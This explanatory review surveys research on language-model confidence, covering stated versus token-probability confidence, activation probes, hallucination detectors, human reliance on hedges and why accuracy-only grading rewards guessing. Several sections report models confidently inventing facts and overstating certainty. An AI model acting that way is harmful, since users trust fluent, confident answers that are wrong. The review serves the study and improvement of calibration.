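Stated confidence is still unreliable in newer and larger models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asked for a percentage. It also reports that seven frontier models failed a check of whether their stated confidence carries usable information. In *ConfidenceBench*, several of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline, despite reasonable accuracy.

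Recalibration can't fix a score that is nearly always at the maximum, because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends checking that the scores vary before calibrating them. It tested only bare prompts, and the same models might do better with more elaborate ones.

The wording of a prompt can also change the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompts that asked for confidence in different ways, such as a number between 0.0 and 1.0 or a number between 0 and 10. Stated confidence was not very robust to such changes, though it was more stable in larger models. A threshold that a developer chose using one prompt may therefore not suit another.

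### Correctness or commitment

These tests all treat stated confidence as an estimate, good or bad, of the chance that an answer is right. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind tested whether that is the best description of it. The experiment in Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be right. The prompt doesn't mention any later decision.
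3. The model sees the question and its answer again, without the rating, and makes a choice. It can commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which replaces the answer with "I don't know".

The design comes from experiments on animals. A rat chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. Its willingness to wait indicates how confident it was in its choice. Kumaran's version measures confidence separately from the later choice, so researchers can test how well confidence predicts that choice.

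Kumaran first tested four models that answered without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered up to 2,000 factual questions with four options each, and 500 harder science and engineering questions with ten. Kumaran compared two kinds of stated confidence, a ten-step labelled scale and a number from 0 to 100, with the token probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. The last column shows how much better it predicted the choice to commit or abstain, as a difference in AUROC. The ranges cover the eight combinations of model and question set.

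| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Extra AUROC for the later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Labelled scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

The row for numbers omits the correctness result for Gemma 4 on the harder questions, where more than 98% of its scores were 100. Token probabilities predicted correctness and the model's later choice about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02. The labelled scale predicted correctness only a little better than chance, but it predicted the later choice better, by a median of 0.13.

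This difference could arise even if stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 80% and another 100 a confidence of 60%, is right at exactly those rates, and abstains whenever its confidence is 60%. Its confidence perfectly predicts whether it abstains, with an AUROC of 1. But 20 of the answers given at 80% confidence are wrong and 60 of those given at 60% are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.62.

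To remove the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, Kumaran fitted a straight line predicting each rating from the token probability and kept the residual, the amount by which the rating was higher or lower than predicted. On the labelled scale, this residual still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probability that stated confidence could explain, the residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and the choice (0.63). Controlling for the difficulty of each factual question made almost no difference.

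Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. The residuals show that ratings and choices share something that has little to do with whether the answer is right. They don't show what it is, because they would look much the same if the model mistakenly judged an answer to be correct, and that judgement raised the rating and then led the model to commit. Kumaran accepts that stated confidence contains some information about correctness, and that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. Under both interpretations, a wrong answer can get a high rating, which makes errors harder to catch.

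The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 in its thinking mode. They were tested on two additional sets of questions, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, which requires written answers. Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, by a median of 0.16.

But token probabilities lost their advantage in these models, probably because the reasoning had largely settled the answer before the software read them. Stated confidence was better at identifying right answers in four of the seven combinations for which token probabilities were available. For Qwen 3 on the ten-option questions, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for token probabilities. This makes the conclusion less secure for reasoning models, because Kumaran's analysis depends on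 a good independent measure of the evidence for an answer.

### Evidence from inside the model

Kumaran then tested whether the models' internal activations predicted the later choice. In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The model had not yet seen the prompt that offered the choice. A second probe, trained to predict whether the answer was right, reached only 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. Results for Gemma 3 were similar.

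A probe shows only that the information is there, so Kumaran also changed the activations to see whether the behaviour would change. This technique, activation steering, adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. The test had four steps:

1. Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations over 100 right answers with high stated confidence and 100 right answers with low stated confidence. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for stated confidence.
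2. The same procedure with token probabilities gave a second direction.
3. Kumaran subtracted from the first direction whatever it shared with the second.
4. While the model was choosing whether to commit, the software pushed its activations up or down along the remaining direction, on 200 questions that had played no part in the earlier steps.

Pushing towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence reduced abstention, but by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model already abstained only about 15% of the time. Kumaran tested the part of the direction specific to token probabilities in the same way, and it also shifted the model's choice of whether to abstain.

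The steering test supports the narrow causal claim that an internal state associated with stated confidence, and separate from token probability, can influence whether the model commits to an answer. It doesn't show that writing "60%" makes a model abstain. The evidence also comes from only one model, since the two directions were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

### Stated confidence as a trigger for abstention

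Software can use stated confidence to withhold every answer below some threshold. Kumaran's results suggest that this would partly duplicate the choice the model would make if offered the option to abstain. In those results, GPT-4o answered 64% of the factual questions correctly. When allowed to abstain, it did so on 85% of the questions it had answered wrongly, but also on 65% of those it had answered correctly. In 1,000 questions, it would give about 222 right answers and 56 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the answers it gave would rise to 80%, but it would withhold 415 right answers.

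How often the model abstained also depended on the prompt. The standard prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the same questions fell from 72% to 35%. Stated confidence was still a better predictor of abstention than of correctness.

To check whether such a system's confidence scores are accurate, developers need to compare them with graded answers, on the same kind of task and with the same prompt that the system will use. A model that states low confidence and then declines to answer can easily appear to have good self-knowledge, but both responses could depend on the same mistaken judgement.

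Stated confidence is still useful as a trigger. Every model in the experiment abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by between 3 and 26 percentage points. Token probabilities are the better choice when they are available and the model picks from a list without reasoning. For a reasoning model, stated confidence may be the best signal that a single run provides. A threshold on it can reduce errors, as long as the developer has measured how many right answers it will also withhold.

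### What people hear

Even well-calibrated confidence is no use if readers misunderstand it, and confidence stated in words is easy to misunderstand. Studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or, if two events are equally common, when the consequences are worse.

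*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had language models convert probability phrases into numbers and back. Most models were consistent, but for a few, the two directions matched no better than chance. Even a consistent model can mislead a reader who attaches a different number to the word, and stating a percentage avoids that mismatch.

Small differences in wording can have large effects on what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

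| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests there were only about 25 judgements for each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for that. People also mostly relied on "I would answer it's", even though it doesn't express any level of confidence.

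*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that English-language models were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. If so, people's strong reactions to these phrases lead them to rely more on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### An experiment on what readers can detect

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how well readers judge models' answers. The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each of them 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

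GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' normal explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and across all the questions, they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence, which suggests that the explanations conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

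The second experiment, with 179 participants, varied how confident the model said it was (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. With no explanation, participants saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

The stated confidence and the length of the explanation both affected what people believed. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence. The factor was over 100 for each step from "sure" down to "not sure", 25 for long versus short explanations, and over 100 for short explanations versus none.

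The extra length made people more confident without improving their judgment. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, too small a difference to show that either was better. An AI system that writes a longer justification can therefore gain trust that its accuracy doesn't warrant. This is a particular concern when people review long reports and plans, because most of what they see is fluent explanation.

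Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers worded "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was middling and "sure" when it was high. In this subset, participants' estimates were much better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Because this result comes from sorting existing data, the experiment doesn't show that people would respond the same way to a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

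The software chose the phrase based on the model's confidence, which it took from token probabilities. Kumaran found that token probabilities follow correctness more closely than stated confidence does, which is a reason to prefer this method to letting the model choose its own phrase, at least for models that answer without reasoning.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers, but it did not make their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning helps only if the reader can act on it, for example by looking up the answer or passing the question to an expert.

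*U-Lens* (2026), a paper on designs for showing uncertainty in long answers, lists studies in which hedges changed how much people trusted a model, how often they agreed with it and how well they did their task.

### Missing caveats in everyday chatbots

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to study how chatbots express doubt in normal use, which experiments with added phrases don't show. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on five criteria, including whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty and whether it indicated that its information might be out of date.

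Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. One abandoned a coherent answer. The report used 22 questions, so it is better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how common they are.

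A confidence score would not have fixed the mistake about the four nations. A reader in Scotland who sees a rule for England marked "80% confident" still doesn't know what the doubt is about. "This applies in England; the rules in Scotland differ" is much more useful, because the reader then knows what to check. The chatbot could also ask where the user lives. Repeating the questions daily revealed inconsistencies that an ordinary user, who asks once, could not notice.

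### Judging text by the decisions it leads to

Calibration has no obvious meaning for a long answer, which may contain dozens of claims, some with percentages, some with hedges and some with neither. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the calibration of the reader's forecasts instead of the text's.

In their main example, a model writes a clinical note and a doctor reads it. The doctor then forecasts the answer to a question, such as which condition the patient has, perhaps giving 20% to condition A and 80% to condition B. The model counts as calibrated for this doctor if the doctor's forecasts are calibrated. The note can use numbers, phrases or a list of alternatives, as long as the reader ends up with the right probabilities.

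Probabilities matter because the best decision often depends on more than the most likely diagnosis. Suppose treating for A when the patient has B does ten units of harm, and treating for B when the patient has A does one. If A has a probability of 80%, treating for A has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10, or 2, and treating for B has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. The doctor should treat for B even though A is four times as likely. A note containing only "the patient has A" would lead to the worse choice, as would a system that declined to answer and gave the doctor no probabilities. Band and colleagues object to abstention in general because it gives the reader no plausible answers to weigh.

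A text's score is the logarithm of the probability that its reader gave to the correct answer. The score is ln 0.6, or −0.51, if the reader gave that answer 60%, and −4.61 if the text misled the reader into giving it 1%, so the rule penalizes confident mistakes far more than doubt. The rule is proper, like the Brier score, which means that a text gets the best expected score by leading the reader to the true probabilities.

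Band and colleagues used this score to train Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that include statements of confidence. The trained model was about as accurate as strong alternatives trained for factual accuracy, and significantly better calibrated. It kept this advantage on scientific and biomedical questions and on biographies, a task it had not been trained on.

The definition refers to a particular reader, which is its strength but also its main difficulty. The same paragraph may help a careful specialist make accurate forecasts but make a layperson overconfident, as the longer explanations did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Real decisions are also hard to observe, so Band and colleagues trained the model on questions from an existing test instead. To find out whether a system's hedges work, a developer would still have to test them on the people who will rely on it, with the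 decisions those people face.

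## Confidence read from a model's internal activity

People with access to a model's internals can look for signs of error in the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, rather than relying on its words or token probabilities. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on these internal numbers.

### How a probe works

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, often several thousand of them, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. Building a probe takes four steps:

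1. The model answers a set of questions with known answers.
2. Software saves the activations from one layer at one position, such as the last token of the answer.
3. The software grades each answer as right or wrong.
4. It finds the weights that best predict the grades from the activations.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard formula:

probability of being right = σ(w · h + b)

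Here h is the list of activations, w contains a weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Suppose there are only three activations, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, and b is −0.6. The weighted sum plus b is 0.9, which gives a probability of 0.71. With 4,096 activations, the probe has 4,097 numbers to fit, including b. More complex probes may not help. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that small two-layer networks performed no differently from linear probes.

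The labels can be grades for single answers or success rates over many attempts. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used both, with 50 attempts per question for the success rates. Repeated attempts take more compute, but they distinguish questions the model usually gets right from those it got right by luck.

A probe may need few labels. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers to 50 questions, and scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. This took under five minutes on a consumer graphics card, and using 100 questions did not improve the results. The score detected errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probabilities.

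Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations while producing its answer. But the user needs access to those activations, as Liu and colleagues note of trained estimators in general. Developers and anyone running a model with downloadable weights have that access, but most customers of a commercial model don't.

A probe's main advantage is that its score doesn't depend on what the model writes about its own confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe was better calibrated but no better at finding errors. Recalibration can remove much of a probe's advantage in calibration. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a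 linear probe had a Brier score of 0.184 after recalibration, compared with 0.187 for the best confidence score computed from the model's outputs.

### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers first had the models judge their own answers using P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true. Without examples in the prompt, these scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

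They then trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right, called P(IK) for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". This training changed the whole model, so P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense, but the results showed that a model could learn to make such predictions.

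The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's scores carried over to other tasks. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the Brier score.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
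| School mathematics problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were much too low or too high for many of them. On passages, its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give. Training on more tasks helped even with the school mathematics problems, which were not in the training data.

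P(IK) also changed with new information. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

A score like this might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models on different data and compared their scores on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only A got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. Each model's scores therefore partly reflected its own knowledge, but the difference was only about six percentage points. A difficulty score is still useful to a reviewer, but it won't reveal when a model lacks knowledge of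 an easy subject that most models know.

More recent probes make similar predictions without changing the model. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B before the model writes any tokens. Question length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.58, and subject popularity alone at most 0.60, so neither explains the result. But the test compared questions the model knew with questions it got wrong in all eight attempts. It left out questions the model sometimes gets right, which are harder to classify.

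### Semantic entropy from a single pass

Computing semantic entropy normally requires sampling about ten answers to each question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict it from the model's activations for one answer. They sampled ten answers per question to build the training data, but new questions needed no extra samples. The labels were "high entropy" and "low entropy", so nobody had to supply correct answers.

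The paper tested the probes on five models, using four sets of questions that covered trivia, reading passages, biomedicine and real Google queries. The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. The probes did nearly as well with activations from the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer.

When the test questions came from the same set as the training questions, these entropy probes found errors about as well as correctness probes, which are trained on whether answers were right or wrong. When Kossen and colleagues trained on three sets and tested on the fourth, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11 on average. This may be because a correctness probe learns which subjects in its training set are hard, which doesn't help with another set. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly still worked better than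 either kind of probe.

One experiment tested whether the probes respond to the model's uncertainty or only to the type of question. When Kossen and colleagues added a background passage containing the answer, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on trivia rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's score fell too, although its training data contained no such passages. Results on the biomedical set are weaker evidence because it includes many yes-or-no questions. These have low entropy because there are few possible answers, so a probe could perform well there just by recognising them.

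Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, so even a perfect entropy probe would miss them too. Correctness probes might catch such errors, but the evidence conflicts. Tan and colleagues' probes detected them fairly well, though training and testing on questions from the same set may have made this easier. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which read reasoning models' internal activity just before they answered, did not detect them.

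### Flagging invented names and facts

A single score for a long answer doesn't show the reader which parts to check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token as the model writes it. The probes target invented names, dates, citations and similar details.

To get labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each such detail in about 25,000 answers, most of them long, and mark details without good support as invented. Each detail's score was the highest score among its tokens, because an error may lie in only one token, such as the last digits of "born in 2002".

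The researchers compared linear probes, which leave the model unchanged, with probes trained alongside adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model. Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, and its middle column shows the best score among perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy.

| Test set | Best output-based score | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
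|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no mathematics problems or HealthBench medical questions, so the probes had learned something broader than the details in their training set. But for Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

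On LongFact, the probe with adapters had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 72% of invented details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of genuine ones. At those rates, if a set of reports contained 1,000 details, 100 of them invented, the probe would flag 72 invented details and 90 genuine ones. A reviewer who checked only these would check 162 details instead of 1,000, but would miss 28 inventions. Obeso and colleagues consider this accuracy insufficient for high-stakes use. The probes also target details that are false in themselves, so they can miss a false connection between two real people.

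The labels contain errors too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test with errors planted in Wikipedia text, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

A probe trained on one model could also check text from another, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the one it achieved on text from the model it was trained on. This partly solves the access problem, because someone could run a closed model's answers through an open model and apply the probe to the open model's activations. It also suggests that the probes mostly detect claims that the reading model represents as false, rather than uncertainty inside the model that wrote them. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller reading model lacked the knowledge to check it.

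### How a familiar name can lead to an invention

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) changed a model's activations, as Kumaran did, to test whether the model uses the information that a probe can read. It found directions associated with known and unknown movies, cities, players and songs. Pushing the activations along these directions could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't. The directions came from a base model but also affected the chat model's refusals, which suggests that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism.

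*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, found by tracing circuits, which are groups of internal features that affect one another and the output. By default, one circuit leads the model to decline to answer. When a question concerns something the model knows, other features suppress that circuit and the model answers.

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the refusal mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the facts. Recognition suppresses the refusal, and the model invents an answer. This would explain why a model might decline a question about an obscure person but confidently give false information about a famous one.

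The researchers also made the familiarity signal misfire on purpose. Claude initially declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When they activated the features for a familiar name, it began to make up an answer, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. Because a false familiarity signal can cause Claude to make up an answer, a probe that relied on the same signal would probably miss these errors.

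The evidence covers few cases. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* studies simple tasks chosen to represent ten behaviours in one model, and its method reveals only part of what the model computes. The experiments therefore don't show how often misfires cause the model to make up answers in ordinary use. Kumaran's steering test, which linked an internal confidence signal to abstention, also used only one model.

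### Correctness or something correlated with it

A high AUROC is less impressive if a simpler signal does as well. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measures how much adding activations improves a strong error detector trained on the prompt, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement between samples.

In one task, two small models had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues. Activations raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. There was little room for improvement, since the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the detector could also read the model's full response.

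*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most three percentage points over features of the prompt, such as the category of question. On obscure questions, activations made the predictions slightly worse. The paper plausibly suggests that a model's activations must contain its decision to refuse, because the model makes that decision, but may not represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

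In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave an even simpler explanation for a probe result that seemed to reveal hidden knowledge. Much of the information was already in the model's output scores. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, while the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without access to the activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score gap.

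When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. These small models often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were easy to see. But in the yes-or-no task, the probe usually distinguished true conclusions from false ones made of the same words (AUROC of about 0.90), which suggests that probes can detect more than superficial features.

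Obeso and colleagues' probes had a much larger advantage on long answers, but they compared the probes with individual output-based scores, not with a combined detector like Li and colleagues'. Their results are good evidence that a probe beats semantic entropy at finding invented details, though they don't show how much of that advantage requires access to the model's activations.

### Moving a probe to a new task

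Armstrong and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why probes transfer poorly. In two of the smallest models they tested, the directions that separated right answers from wrong were almost unrelated across science questions, general knowledge and common misconceptions, while a third model showed some overlap. A direction learned from science questions worked on related school subjects but failed on misconceptions. They have since given the paper a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

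Sometimes only a probe's probabilities fail to transfer to a new task. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe trained on factual questions still ranked answers to mathematics problems usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were correct. Recalibrating the probe on graded answers from the new task can fix that. If the ranking has failed too, as it did on misconceptions, the developer needs to train a new probe.

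## Training models to report calibrated confidence and to decline

Developers can train a model to state confidence that matches how often it is right, or to answer "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. Unlike probes and recalibration, this changes the model. Ordinary training does not reliably teach either behavior, partly because the usual way of grading answers gives guessing a higher score, on average, than admitting ignorance.

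### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns 0. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average guessing never scores worse than declining and nearly always scores better.

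Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess a quarter of the rest correctly. One declines the 40 questions it can't answer and scores 60. The other guesses, and on average it scores 70 and gives 30 false answers. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher, and a developer who trained for leaderboard results would end up with a model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patches work, and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rate a refusal below an answer containing made-up facts. The researchers therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. Web search doesn't remove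 the incentive to guess, since a guess can still earn credit when the search finds nothing.

This argument gives the direction of the incentive, but not the number of false answers it causes. Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues are consistent with the argument, since many models became overconfident after training that went beyond imitating text.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost more than refusals. A tester chooses a threshold t, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is then:

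p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive, and answering is better than declining, only when the chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) With a penalty of 3, an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, while one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. The guesser in the example above would score 70 − 30 × 3, or −20, and the model that declined would still score 60.

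Some school examinations have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also tried them on language models, but usually without stating the penalty in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. If testers hide it, no single model can be best for every penalty, because a model that declines more often scores better when the penalty is high and worse when it is low. If testers state it, the same model can answer a question at a threshold of 50% and decline it at 90%.

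They call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the errors, without asking the model for a percentage. But it covers only the choice between answering and declining, and treats all errors as equally bad. A model that hedges, leaves out a doubtful detail or asks what the user meant doesn't fit the scheme well.

### Why base models invent rare facts

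Better grading would mainly affect fine-tuning. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model would invent some facts even if every sentence in its training data were true.

Their proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts about who ate what for lunch contain a fact that appears nowhere else. Facts that appear only once are a sign that many more remain unseen, and Turing's method estimates that about 20% of future posts will contain a new one. A model whose probabilities match the text must therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches it has never read about. Nearly all of that 20% goes to false combinations of person, food and restaurant, because they vastly outnumber the true ones and the model can't tell which are which.

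The simplest version of the result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The proof assumes that:

- the facts are arbitrary, so that the training text gives no clue to the ones it leaves out;
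- each document contains at most one such fact, and all of them are true;
- the documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change;
- after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true (a weaker bound allows some variation);
- the model writes without a prompt.

"Miscalibration" in this formula means that the model produces statements more or less often than they occur in ordinary text, whereas calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy. A model that declined whenever it didn't know would be badly miscalibrated by Kalai and Vempala's measure, because ordinary text contains few refusals, but its stated confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out training a model to report its confidence accurately and decline when it should.

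The framework also defines facts in an unusual way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it. If a model trained on Wikipedia made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, the statement would count as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala chose this definition for simplicity and write that the results don't depend on it.

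Kalai and colleagues later extended the bound to models that respond to prompts and can decline. If 20% of the birthdays in 100 million training examples appear exactly once, a base model that matches the text would give a wrong date for at least about 18% of birthday questions. Small correction terms in the formula account for the two-point difference.

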